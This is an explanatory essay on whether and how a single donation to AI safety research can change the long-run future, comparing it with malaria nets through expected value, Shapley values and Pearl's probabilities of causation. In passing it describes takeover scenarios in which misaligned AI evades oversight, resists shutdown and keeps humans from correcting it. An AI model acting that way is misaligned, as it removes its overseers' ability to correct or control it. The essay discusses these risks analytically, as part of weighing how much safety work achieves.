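# Can one donation decide how the long-run future goes, and how can its impact be estimated?

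## The question and the ideas it needs

The impact of a donation is the difference between what happens with the gift and what would have happened without it. Charity evaluators call this counterfactual impact, and for many charities they can estimate it by comparing people who received help with similar people who did not. That method does not work for a gift meant to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, because there is only one world, and it either suffers the catastrophe or escapes it. The problem is especially acute for donors who give to reduce the danger from advanced artificial intelligence. The outcome they hope to change may be the largest there is, and the chance that any one gift changes it is very small.

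Suppose a donor has $10,000 to give to one of two organisations. One researches AI safety, the field that tries to keep very capable AI systems from causing serious harm. The other, the Against Malaria Foundation, buys insecticide-treated nets for people in malarial countries. The donor wants to know which gift would do more good, and whether the gift to AI safety could decide how the long-run future goes.

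There are good figures for the nets. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones, directed money to the foundation in 2022–2024 at an average cost of $5,500 per life saved, or 1.8 lives for each $10,000, according to its *Our Top Charities*. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* (2026) estimates that a newer grant of $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo will avert roughly 67,000 deaths, or 2.4 for each $10,000. The second figure somewhat overstates the grant's effect because another funder pays for much of the distribution, so two lives for each $10,000 is a fair round estimate.

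The grant covers 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks only 46 million of them would have gone undistributed without it. Other people would have distributed the rest anyway, so a donor who took credit for all 92 million would overstate the grant's counterfactual impact.

AI safety lacks the kind of evidence behind this estimate. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that net campaigns reach the country's provinces at different times, so researchers could compare households that lived near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had new nets. They found fewer malaria infections and fewer child deaths on the side with new nets. The donor will never learn which two children lived because of the $10,000, but has solid reasons to believe the estimated rate. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for AI safety,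 because they would need a second Earth without the extra $10,000 of safety research.

### Expected value

To compare a fairly dependable benefit with a remote chance of an enormous one, most people who work on the question start with expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a lottery sells 1,000 tickets and pays a single prize of $5,000. Each ticket has a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $5,000 and otherwise wins nothing, so its expected value is $5. This is the average amount a buyer would win per ticket over a very long run of such lotteries, although no single ticket pays $5.

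Expected value can also be measured in lives instead of dollars. A programme with a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 5,000 people has an expected value of five lives, more than twice that of spending $10,000 on the nets. Someone who ranks options by expected value alone prefers the programme, even though it has a 999-in-1,000 chance of saving nobody. Decision theorists dispute whether this is the right way to choose when the probability is minute. The problem is called Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades the philosopher Pascal to hand over his money by promising an implausible but enormous reward.

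### Existential catastrophe and AI

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. A permanent global dictatorship might qualify even if everyone survived, but a war that killed a billion people might not qualify if civilisation recovered.

Companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people at almost every task. The worry is that their training methods may give such a system goals its makers didn't intend, and that it would then have a reason to keep humans from correcting it. If it were capable enough to succeed, humans would lose control for good. Older writing calls a system with unintended goals "unfriendly"; the usual word now is "misaligned". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts to review the evidence on this and other dangers.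 According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy (*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*), the scenarios in which people lose control involve systems that can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into protective measures. Deaths on that scale differ from an existential catastrophe because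 humanity could recover from them, and could also lose control of its future without them.

Estimates of the chance of extinction vary by a similar amount. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5% chance of extinction or something like it, though the median was 10% for one version of the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Rose Hadshar wrote up with the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate prediction records, put it at 0.38%.

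### Baseline risk and the chance of being decisive

All of these figures are estimates of baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens, popularly called p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine it, and that people who quote a number may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

A donor needs a different quantity, the chance of being decisive, which is the probability that the gift turns a bad outcome into a good one. People easily confuse this chance with baseline risk. Critics compare AI safety to Pascal's mugging, and defenders reply that it cannot be one because p(doom) is high. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) thinks both are wrong and explains why with a story in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*.

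Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven (heads) or hell (tails). In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the probability that he is telling the truth is one in a bajillion, where "bajillion" stands for some absurdly large number. He reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

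The answer is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the 50% is the baseline risk and would be the same if the stranger didn't exist. The relevant probability is the chance that paying him changes the result. That is one in a bajillion multiplied by one half, because half the time the coin would have landed heads anyway. On these numbers, paying still saves five people in expectation, which makes the story uncomfortable for anyone who ranks options by expected value alone. The story would work as well without the theology, with an asteroid that has an even chance of striking the Earth in place of the coin.

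The same reasoning gives a general relation:

*chance of being decisive = baseline risk × chance that the gift averts the catastrophe, if one was otherwise coming*

Baseline risk is therefore only an upper limit on the chance that a gift is decisive. If p(doom) is 10%, that chance can be anywhere from zero to 10%. A higher p(doom) also doesn't always make a gift more valuable. Axios reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the figure at 99% or more. Someone might reach a number that high by concluding that the problem has no solution, in which case they would expect a donation to solve it to achieve almost nothing.

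Despite this, Thornley does not dismiss AI safety. He thinks an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is "high, or at least high enough". The reason he gives in the post is that the situation is still unsettled and almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company, so influence can pass along the chain. This makes the chance much better than one in a bajillion, but it does not establish much more than that. The chance could still be one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and a donor would treat those very differently. The argument is also about a person, who can use their time and contacts, whereas a $10,000 donation works only through what the organisation does with it.

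One reader of the post asked Thornley what he estimated the probability to be, given everyone else already working on the same outcome, and how large it would have to be to justify devoting a career to the problem. The post contains no number. Another reader objected to the comparison with the alley because the stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing, while work on AI safety can backfire. Most people in the field believe that some respected projects are raising the risk, though they disagree about which ones. This second objection seems more damaging. Thornley could in principle supply the missing number, and even a rough one would help, but a chance of doing harm has to be subtracted and could make the total negative.

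Two further replies to the post on the forum LessWrong defend the people Thornley criticises. According to the first, "p(doom) is high" is a reasonable answer when the question is whether a government should act, because few doubt that a government could reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley accepted this, but said the assumption that an individual could reduce the risk is too doubtful to leave unstated. The second reply is about small effects that add up. Suppose a huge number of payments like the one in the alley would together certainly make a large difference. Anyone who refuses each payment because its effect is tiny ends up refusing all of them, and everyone goes to hell. Ten thousand donors who could together noticeably lower the risk from AI are in a similar position. The commenter conceded that a decision by all of them differs from a decision by one. The argument still shows that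 a small chance of being decisive is no evidence that the whole effort is futile.

### Where the question came from

Donors were having this argument long before newspapers used the term p(doom). By 2010 the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was asking the public for money to make advanced AI safe. That winter Michael Anissimov announced the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, in which Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans would match other people's gifts dollar for dollar. Tallinn said he was giving because "we have only one shot at getting the transition right" when machines overtake human intelligence. The comments beneath the appeal raised most of the points now in dispute. One reader observed that anybody who thinks $10,000 well spent on the institute must already believe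 it does much more good there than saving a child's life in a poor country. Supporters calculated lives saved per dollar, and a critic replied that effects so small might just as easily be harmful. Philosophers later developed a broader position, longtermism, which holds that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do now, largely because so many people may live in it. The dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* adapts the mugger to criticise this position. He first gets Pascal to agree that most future people will have lives worth living, and then describes a secret organisation whose engineered disease will prevent those people from ever existing.

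### The estimate as a product

One sceptic in that 2010–11 discussion tried to estimate the answer by multiplying probabilities. He gave a 0.1% chance that an AI would rapidly improve itself beyond human control, 5% that this would threaten humanity's existence, 0.01% that the institute would prevent it, and 60% that the institute could be trusted. The product is three in a billion. Another commenter pointed out that this left out how much the institute's chance of success would change with its income. A donor needs to know that because a donation adds only a little to what others are already giving, and the sceptic had estimated what the whole organisation might achieve.

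A version that starts from the gift has three factors:

**expected impact = chance the money changes what is done × net risk removed if it does × value at stake**

The chance that the money changes what is done is the chance that the organisation does work it would otherwise have dropped, such as employing a researcher for another month. If another funder would have covered the cost, the $10,000 may not change the research.

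Net risk removed is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that this extra work causes, after subtracting any chance that it makes catastrophe more likely. An example from the same discussion has a two-in-a-million chance of making things better and a one-in-a-million chance of making them worse, for a net gain of one in a million. Researchers often measure such reductions in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point, though a gift of $10,000 would ordinarily remove only a tiny fraction of one. This factor already accounts for baseline risk, since work can avert only a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, so multiplying by p(doom) would count that risk twice.

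The value at stake is how much better the future would be without the catastrophe than with it. For extinction, that is about 8 billion lives if the donor counts only people alive today. Longtermists would add everyone who might live later, which makes the number far larger and much harder to defend.

If, as placeholder values, the $10,000 has a one-in-two chance of changing what the organisation does, the extra work removes a net one-in-100-million risk, and 8 billion lives are at stake, the expected impact is 40 lives, compared with two for the nets. The two gifts are equal when the product of the first two factors is one in four billion. Intuition is of little use in judging whether a real gift exceeds a probability that small. If the net risk removed is instead one in 100 billion, the AI safety gift saves 0.04 lives in expectation, a fiftieth of what the nets save. If the work does even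 slightly more harm than good, the expected impact is negative, and it becomes more negative as the value at stake grows.

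## What makes a donation the decisive cause

The test for a decisive gift is much like the "but-for" test courts use to decide who caused an injury, which an act passes only if the injury would not have happened without it. This test works well when one person acts alone, but it gives odd results when several people pay for the same thing, and most charities have several donors.

Suppose an AI safety project needs at least $300,000 to run, and three donors give $100,000 each. If any one of them had kept the money, the project would have collapsed, so every gift passes the but-for test and every donor can truthfully claim the whole project as counterfactual impact. Adding their claims together would count the same project three times.

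If a fourth donor also gives $100,000, the project has $100,000 more than it can use. It would still have gone ahead if any one of the four had given nothing, so each donor's counterfactual impact is zero. Yet the project would not exist without their combined gifts. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed.

Neither case is a contradiction, because removing one donor is a different comparison from removing all of them, and the results for single donors need not add up to the result for the group. But anyone who wants to divide the credit needs another measure.

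### Dividing the credit

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern start with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters was necessary. If the candidate wins 11–0, none was, although it seems absurd that nobody's vote contributed. Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to go differently for the act to become necessary. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides for any one vote to become necessary, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

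With three donors, each gift is necessary, so N is zero and each donor's degree of responsibility is 1. With four, one donor would have to drop out before each remaining gift became necessary, so N is one and each donor's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

The Shapley value, a measure from the mathematical theory of cooperation, divides the credit differently. To calculate it, we suppose that the donors arrive one at a time in a random order, credit each donor with whatever changes when they arrive, and average over all the possible orders. The project becomes possible when the third donor arrives, so that donor gets all the credit in that order. With three donors, each arrives third in 1/3 of the orders and so has a Shapley value of 1/3 of the project. With four donors, each has a Shapley value of 1/4.

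Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends the measure to donors as an improvement on counterfactual impact. He derives the same fractions from two of its properties, that the credits always add up to the total and that interchangeable contributors always get equal credit. His example of overdetermination is the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero but a Shapley value of one half.

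| Measure | Three donors | Four donors |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 each, 3 in total | 0 each, 0 in total |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each, 3 in total | 1/2 each, 2 in total |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each, 1 in total | 1/4 each, 1 in total |

Only the Shapley values add up to one project in both cases, which makes them attractive to charities that want to report their joint achievements without double counting.

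### Causes that are not enough by themselves

All three measures assume that the gifts are the only thing the project needs. A good outcome from AI would need much more than money. In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) gives an account of causes that work only in combination. In his example, investigators conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not sufficient for the fire, which also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could have set the house alight. Mackie counts the short-circuit as a cause because it belonged to a set of conditions that were jointly sufficient for the fire, and the rest of the set would not have produced the fire without it. He calls this an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that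 is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

Each $100,000 gift fits the description. Three gifts are sufficient but two are not, and any other three would have worked just as well. A donation to AI safety can at best be a condition of this kind, because a good future also depends on many other things.

Mackie also requires that no other sufficient set of conditions was present at the time, which is usually part of what people mean when they say that the short-circuit caused the fire. If someone had knocked over a lit stove at the same moment, the investigators would hesitate to say so. The four-donor case fails this requirement because, for each donor, the other three made up a sufficient set. On a strict reading, Mackie's account therefore agrees with the but-for test that no single gift caused the project.

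The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test without that requirement, which Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares with his own definition of causation. Under Wright's test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that actually existed and was sufficient for the outcome. All four donors then count as causes, which fits the intuition that they paid for the project together. The test doesn't help much when a donor is still deciding, because a gift can count as a cause even if keeping the money would have changed nothing.

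### The probability that a gift was necessary, sufficient or both

A donor to AI safety has only probabilities to go on. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, defined three that people often confuse, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out what data can establish about each. Applied to a gift, they are:

- *Probability of necessity*: given that the donor gave and the future went well, the probability that it would have gone badly without the gift.
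- *Probability of sufficiency*: given that the donor did not give and the future went badly, the probability that it would have gone well with the gift.
- *Probability of necessity and sufficiency*: the probability, before anyone knows what will happen, that the future goes well with the gift and would go badly without it.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that a donation is decisive. It equals the baseline risk multiplied by the probability of sufficiency, as long as the donor's decision to give is not evidence about how the future will go. Thornley's story of the stranger and the coin is based on this relation.

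The probability of necessity is assessed in hindsight, and it can differ enormously from the probabilities that are useful for making a decision. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a Mr A, who took a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in every 1,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 in every 1,000 who did not take it. Two of the 16 deaths are above the normal rate, so the probability that the drug killed Mr A seems to be one in eight.

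Records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug change the answer. Half of them took it, and 2 in every 1,000 of those died, compared with 28 in every 1,000 of those who avoided it. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug, which is 28 in every 2,000. In a group of 2,000, the 1,000 patients who avoided the drug already account for all 28 deaths. None of the patients who chose the drug would therefore have died without it, so it must have killed Mr A. The probability of necessity is 100%, although taking the drug raises an average patient's risk of death by only 0.2 percentage points.

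The court needs the 100% figure because it is judging a death that has already happened, while a health authority deciding whether to give everyone the drug needs the 0.2 points. A donor is in the health authority's position but has no clinical trial or records to consult.

### The chance of helping minus the chance of harming

The 0.2 points are a difference between two probabilities, and the corresponding difference for a gift is what a donor needs to estimate. The way it relates to the chance of being decisive follows from a simple division. For any gift there are four possibilities, and exactly one of them is true:

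| | Future would go well without the gift | Future would go badly without the gift |
|---|---|---|
| **Future would go well with the gift** | no effect (probability *g*) | gift helps (probability *h*) |
| **Future would go badly with the gift** | gift harms (probability *d*) | no effect (probability *b*) |

The probability of a good future with the gift is the sum of the top row, *g* + *h*. The probability of a good future without it is the sum of the left column, *g* + *d*. Subtracting one from the other removes *g*, the cases that go well regardless:

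**change in the probability of a good future = (*g* + *h*) − (*g* + *d*) = *h* − *d***

The change a gift makes is therefore the chance that it helps, *h*, minus the chance that it harms, *d*. The chance that the gift is decisive is *h* alone, so it equals the change only if *d* is zero, meaning the gift could not do harm under any circumstances. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity.

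Without it, even a perfect experiment cannot reveal *h*. The trial of Mr A's drug would have had the same result whether the drug killed 2 patients in every 1,000 and saved none, or killed 16 and saved 14. Tian and Pearl prove that the chance of being decisive is at least the change in probability and at most the baseline risk. (It also cannot exceed the probability of a good future with the gift, but that matters only when a catastrophe is very likely.) If the baseline risk is 10% and a gift raises the chance of a good future by five in a billion, its chance of being decisive could be anywhere from five in a billion to 10%.

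The donor does not need to know *h* by itself. If the same value is at stake whether the gift helps or harms, the gift's expected impact is that value multiplied by *h* − *d*. With the earlier placeholder figures for the $10,000 gift, *h* − *d* is five in a billion, which could be an eight-in-a-billion chance of helping minus a three-in-a-billion chance of harming. With 8 billion lives at stake, the gift would save 64 lives in expectation by helping and cause the loss of 24 by harming, for the same net 40 as before. A donor who multiplied the chance of being decisive by the number of lives would claim 64.

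The table assumes there is a fact about how the future would go with the gift and without it. Tian and Pearl treat their probabilities as uncertainty about background conditions that are fixed but unknown, and they think this suits a patient's body better than an economy, where conditions keep shifting. If history depends partly on chance, there may be no fact about whether a particular gift was decisive. The donor can still compare the probability of a good future with the gift to the probability without it, which is another reason to use the difference.

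### Doing good directly and improving the outcome

Comparing the future with and without the gift is one way to understand "making a difference". Many people mean something more direct, and the philosophers Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) use an example in *On the desire to make a difference* to show how the two senses differ. Abdullah and Jacinta are each passing a pond where a child is in danger of drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah is better placed to rescue the child efficiently. Jacinta wants to be the one who does good, so she jumps in before he can.

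Jacinta's direct causal impact is a rescue. But the difference she makes depends on what would have happened if she had stayed on the bank, and Abdullah would then have done the job better. If his chance of success was 95% and hers is 80%, her jump lowers the child's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. A donor can make the same mistake by hurrying to fund a researcher whom a better-informed funder was about to support on better terms. The donor's money pays the researcher's salary, but the world is slightly worse than if the donor had held back.

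Greaves and colleagues define the difference an act makes by comparing it with doing nothing, and they acknowledge that "doing nothing" may be hard to define. For example, a donor who keeps $10,000 will eventually spend it on something. The choice of baseline doesn't change whether AI safety or malaria nets has the higher expected value, because the same baseline is subtracted from both. But it does matter to a donor who dislikes risk in the difference they personally make, because their ranking of the options can depend on the baseline.

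Even comparing outcomes can encourage someone to wish for a worse disaster. In another example, Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he saves six people and 14 still die; if it is mild, he saves two and one dies. Someone who mainly wants to make a big difference would hope for the severe landslide. Greaves and colleagues point out that this wish does not lead Jon to do anything bad, because he cannot choose how severe the landslide is and should help in either case. Likewise, a donor who hopes that AI is very dangerous, so that the gift will matter more, has forgotten the reason for giving.

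### Should donors maximise their Shapley value?

Sempere wanted Shapley values to be used for making choices as well as dividing credit. In an example he borrows, Alice and Bob each have $1,000. One project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while two others cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both give to the expensive project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project would fail if either withdrew. If they fund one cheap project each, each has a counterfactual impact of 10, but the total good rises from 15 units to 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the expensive project and 10 for a cheap one, so choosing the higher Shapley value leads them to the better plan.

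The philosopher Toby Ord objected that this works only while both decisions are open. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the expensive project. Alice can complete it, for a total of 15 units, or fund a cheap project, for a total of 10. Applied simply, the Shapley value still favours the cheap project, and the world loses five units. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) replies that Ord's approach invites manipulation, because Bob could commit early to a favourite cause to pull in Alice's money. That is a real danger among donors who deal with each other repeatedly. But if completing the project this year would encourage Bob to do the same next year, that encouragement is a consequence of Alice's choice, and a careful comparison of outcomes would include it.

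Ord's objection draws on Derek Parfit (1984), who argued in *Reasons and Persons* against dividing a benefit equally among everyone who helps to produce it. In his first case, a hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that saves them. Four people are ready to go. A fifth could join them or save ten other people alone. Joining would give the fifth person a share of 20 lives, but the ten people would die and the miners would have been saved anyway. In the second case, there are only four rescuers, all four are needed, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. That rescuer's share of the hundred is only 25 lives, but leaving to save the 50 would let all hundred die. Dividing the benefit equally favours the wrong choice in both cases. Parfit proposes instead that the act that benefits people most is the one that results in the greatest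 total benefit, however many others contribute.

Sempere answers that a full Shapley calculation, unlike equal shares, accounts for what each person could do elsewhere, and he is right about Parfit's cases. With his inputs, the fifth rescuer's Shapley value is 28 for saving the ten and 26 for joining the others. In the second case, it is 62.5 for joining and 50 for leaving. The whole group's total affects a member's Shapley value only in the orders where that member arrives last, which is one order in five for a group of five. A choice that changes only that total therefore changes the member's Shapley value by a fixed fraction of the difference, which is a fifth of ten lives in the first rescue and a quarter of 50 in the second. But the calculation is unnecessary, because to do it the rescuer must already know that one choice saves more people than the other, and that is enough to choose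 between them.

Shapley values also depend on how one counts the participants. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated by a government programme. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, though the same people get vaccinated. Similarly, a blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), points out that if credit is shared equally, paying a robot to deliver a life-saving medicine would be twice as good as paying a person, because there would be nobody to share the credit with.

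Dividing credit equally among all the necessary participants could reverse the choice between AI safety and nets. Sempere suggests that four parties might be necessary for a donation to save a life from malaria: the net charity, GiveWell, someone who popularises effective giving, and the donor. If $10,000 saves two lives, each party is then credited with half a life. If the AI safety gift would save 40 lives in expectation, but only with 100 necessary participants, the donor's share is 0.4 lives. The nets then rank higher, although dividing the credit hasn't changed anyone's chance of survival.

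No one could measure the true Shapley value of work on existential risk either. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026), the same author writing under a username, calls this "even more impossible" than a randomised trial, because it would require many alternative worlds with different contributors missing. He suggests reducing estimates of impact in proportion to the number of people needed. This again divides the credit equally, and Parfit's second rescue shows what goes wrong when donors use equal shares to decide where to give.

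Donors therefore need to compare outcomes when deciding where to give, though dividing the credit afterwards requires something like the Shapley value. Confusing these two tasks explains part of a recent dispute. The philosopher Leif Wenar asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy from malaria, when other people developed the bed net and the boy's mother chose to use it. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues that Wenar makes an error Parfit exposed decades ago. A reader commented that Wenar was discussing credit and Parfit was discussing choice. That seems right, since the mother deserves credit but the donor should still give if the boy would otherwise die.

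The four donors with their $300,000 project still present a difficulty, because if each assumes that the other three will pay, all four keep their money and the project fails. Parfit raised the same problem with two gunmen who shoot a man at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman changes the outcome, yet both surely act wrongly. In 1984 Parfit concluded that an act can be right or wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do good or harm. He took this back in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), where he says that nobody ever needs to appeal to what people do together.

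For donors, at least, uncertainty removes much of the difficulty. A donor's impact is zero only if the other three are certain to give. If each of them is instead as likely to give as not, and they decide independently, the probability that exactly two give is 3/8. The remaining donor then has a 3/8 chance of being decisive, which is a strong reason to contribute. Chockler and Halpern's measure of "blame", the degree of responsibility a person should expect before acting, is slightly higher, at 7/16. The extra 1/16 comes from the one-in-eight chance that all three others give, when the donor would be half responsible for a project that was going ahead anyway. A donor deciding whether the $100,000 would do more good elsewhere should exclude this 1/16 and use 3/8.

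## What a good future requires, and how much of it one gift can affect

After the $300,000 project is funded, its research still has to change how AI turns out. Whether it does depends on conditions outside the project's control, such as whether AI companies use the results and whether competition gives them time to do so. To estimate how much a gift can contribute, a donor has to list the conditions for a good future and decide how they combine.

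Sometimes a good future requires several conditions to all hold. Suppose there are three, with chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, where each figure is the chance that the condition holds if the earlier ones do. The chance of a good future is the product of these chances, 0.12. If a gift adds 0.01 to the first chance, it adds 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.0024 to the chance of a good future. If the other two chances were 0.1 each, the same gift would add only 0.0001.

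Sometimes any one of several routes is enough. Improving one route then matters only where the others fail, so the donor multiplies the improvement by the chance that they all fail. The two models can give opposite advice, as the effect of adding 0.01 to one of three chances shows:

| Chance of each of the other two | Gain if all three must hold | Gain if any one will do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0081 |
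| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 0.0081 | 0.0001 |

A gift can therefore achieve its goal and still not be decisive. Researchers might solve the technical problem, but that would not be sufficient for a good future if a company in a hurry ignored the solution. Solving it would not be necessary if AI progress stalled and nobody ever needed the solution.

A donor can easily mistake progress on one condition for a fall in the risk of catastrophe. The earlier figure of 40 lives used a placeholder, which was that the $10,000 gift lowers that risk by one in 100 million. If the gift instead raises the chance of solving the technical problem by one in 100 million, and the other two conditions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it saves 9.6 lives in expectation. If those probabilities are 0.1 each, it saves 0.4 lives, a fifth as many as the nets save.

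### Three pillars and four routes

The "three pillars" model lists what it would take to avoid disaster from very capable AI. The first is technical alignment, which means knowing how to build such a system so that it won't turn against people, and how to tell whether a given system is safe. The second is careful deployment, which means that anyone able to release a dangerous system recognises the danger and holds back. The third is coordination between developers, so that nobody feels forced to release a system early. The model assumes that a misaligned system, once released, would almost certainly kill everyone.

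Suppose a company has nearly finished aligning its system when it hears, wrongly, that a rival is about to release one. Its leaders think their system is safer, so they release it before it is ready, and it causes a disaster. The lack of coordination was enough to cause this, even though the research was going well and the leaders were trying to be careful.

The pillars can partly substitute for each other. In the model, success takes 100 points, which could be split 33, 33 and 34 or 90, 5 and 5. A complete and cheap technical solution would leave little for careful leaders or treaties to do, although companies would still have to use it. If points are interchangeable, a donor should buy them wherever they are cheapest. If the chances multiply, the same improvement is worth most in the weakest pillar. With the chances above, raising the 0.4 by 0.01 adds 0.0030 to the overall chance, compared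 with 0.0020 for raising the 0.6 by the same amount.

Some people who expect AI to advance gradually reject the assumption that the first misaligned system would be fatal. They think humans could control the early systems and use them to speed up safety research. The three pillars would still be needed eventually, but there would be more time to build them and more chances to learn from mistakes.

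Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, use the any-will-do model instead. They describe four routes by which humanity could survive, each with its own obstacle:

| Route | How humanity survives | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Money and talent are pouring into AI, and capabilities keep improving |
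| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race, and no one of them can stop it alone |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | AI and humans may compete for resources, and humans plan to control AI |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards |

Cappelen and colleagues combine the routes by asking how likely each is to work if the earlier ones have failed. In their analogy, two companies might each send a boat to someone stranded on an island, and the second company improves the chance of rescue only if it would send a boat when the first did not. If each of the four routes had a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones failed, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%. To get that below 1%, each route would need about a 68% chance.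 Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who rules out a significant risk is unreasonably confident in these routes.

The two models fit together because the three pillars describe much of what the alignment route requires. A gift to alignment research makes the difference only if the other pillars hold and the other routes fail. If there is a one-in-eight chance that technical plateau, cultural plateau and oversight would all fail, the estimate falls from 9.6 lives to 1.2, fewer than the nets save. The calculation is rough, since a ban and good coordination overlap, but it shows how a donor who considers only one route can overestimate a gift.

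### Conditions that succeed or fail together

The three pillars are probably not independent, because a world that understands the danger is likely to do better on all of them. If each has a 10% chance, humanity's chance of achieving all three is therefore probably higher than the one in a thousand you would get by multiplying. Progress on one pillar can also help another. For example, if researchers could reliably read an AI's intentions, company leaders would find it much easier to decide whether to release it.

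Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent, with a 0.9 chance of success on each pillar, or chaotic, with a 0.1 chance on each. Each of the three pillars then has an overall chance of 0.5, and multiplying these gives 0.125. But the true chance that all three hold is 0.365, nearly three times as high, because they tend to hold or fail together.

When any one route would be enough, correlation between the routes makes it more likely that all of them fail. Three survival routes with the same chances would all fail with a probability of 0.365, instead of 0.125 if they were independent. Grossi (2025) makes a similar criticism of Cappelen and colleagues in the commentary *What are the odds?*, arguing that because the layers of safety are related, someone with no evidence either way should expect doom to be more likely than it first appears. The right remedy is to estimate each route's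 chance of success on the assumption that the others have failed, provided the estimates actually take those failures into account.

Correlation also changes the value of a gift. In this example, raising the chance of one condition by 0.01 in both kinds of world raises the overall chance of a good future by 0.0041, compared with 0.0025 if the conditions were independent. Almost all of this gain comes from the competent world if every condition must hold, and from the chaotic world if any one of them is enough.

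### Long chains of steps

Nearly any claim can look improbable if it is broken into enough steps. In the comments on the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), a reader called Arepo listed about a dozen things a person must believe to think that extinction from AI is the most important problem to work on, such as that AI will develop malevolent goals despite its developers' efforts to prevent this, that progress will continue exponentially, and that nobody will shut the system down in time. Arepo weakly believed most of them, but thought that even weakly believing all of them would leave "extremely low total concern".

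Ten steps with a 60% chance each multiply to only 0.6%, while ten at 80% multiply to 11%. Small errors compound, so estimating each of ten steps a fifth too low makes the product about nine times too low. The sceptic who arrived at three in a billion in the 2010–11 discussion ran the same risk with only four steps.

Arepo is right that an argument is no more likely to be true than its weakest necessary step. But each step's probability should assume that the earlier steps are true, which often makes it much higher. If an AI has developed malevolent goals despite training designed to prevent them, adding the condition that its developers didn't want this barely lowers the overall probability. Some steps may also be unnecessary. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, placed in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, could threaten humanity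 even if none were superintelligent.

Breaking the problem into steps still helps to find places to intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes four stages: an initial failure, its spread, the failure of a protective barrier, and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery. It explains each stage separately and gives no overall probability. A donor could use such a list to ask which stage a project would interrupt, even without knowing how likely every stage is.

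The opposite mistake is leaving out a route. Multiplying the chances that the four known routes fail overstates the danger if humanity could also survive in a fifth way. For example, many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check even if humans could not control any of them.

### Surviving and flourishing

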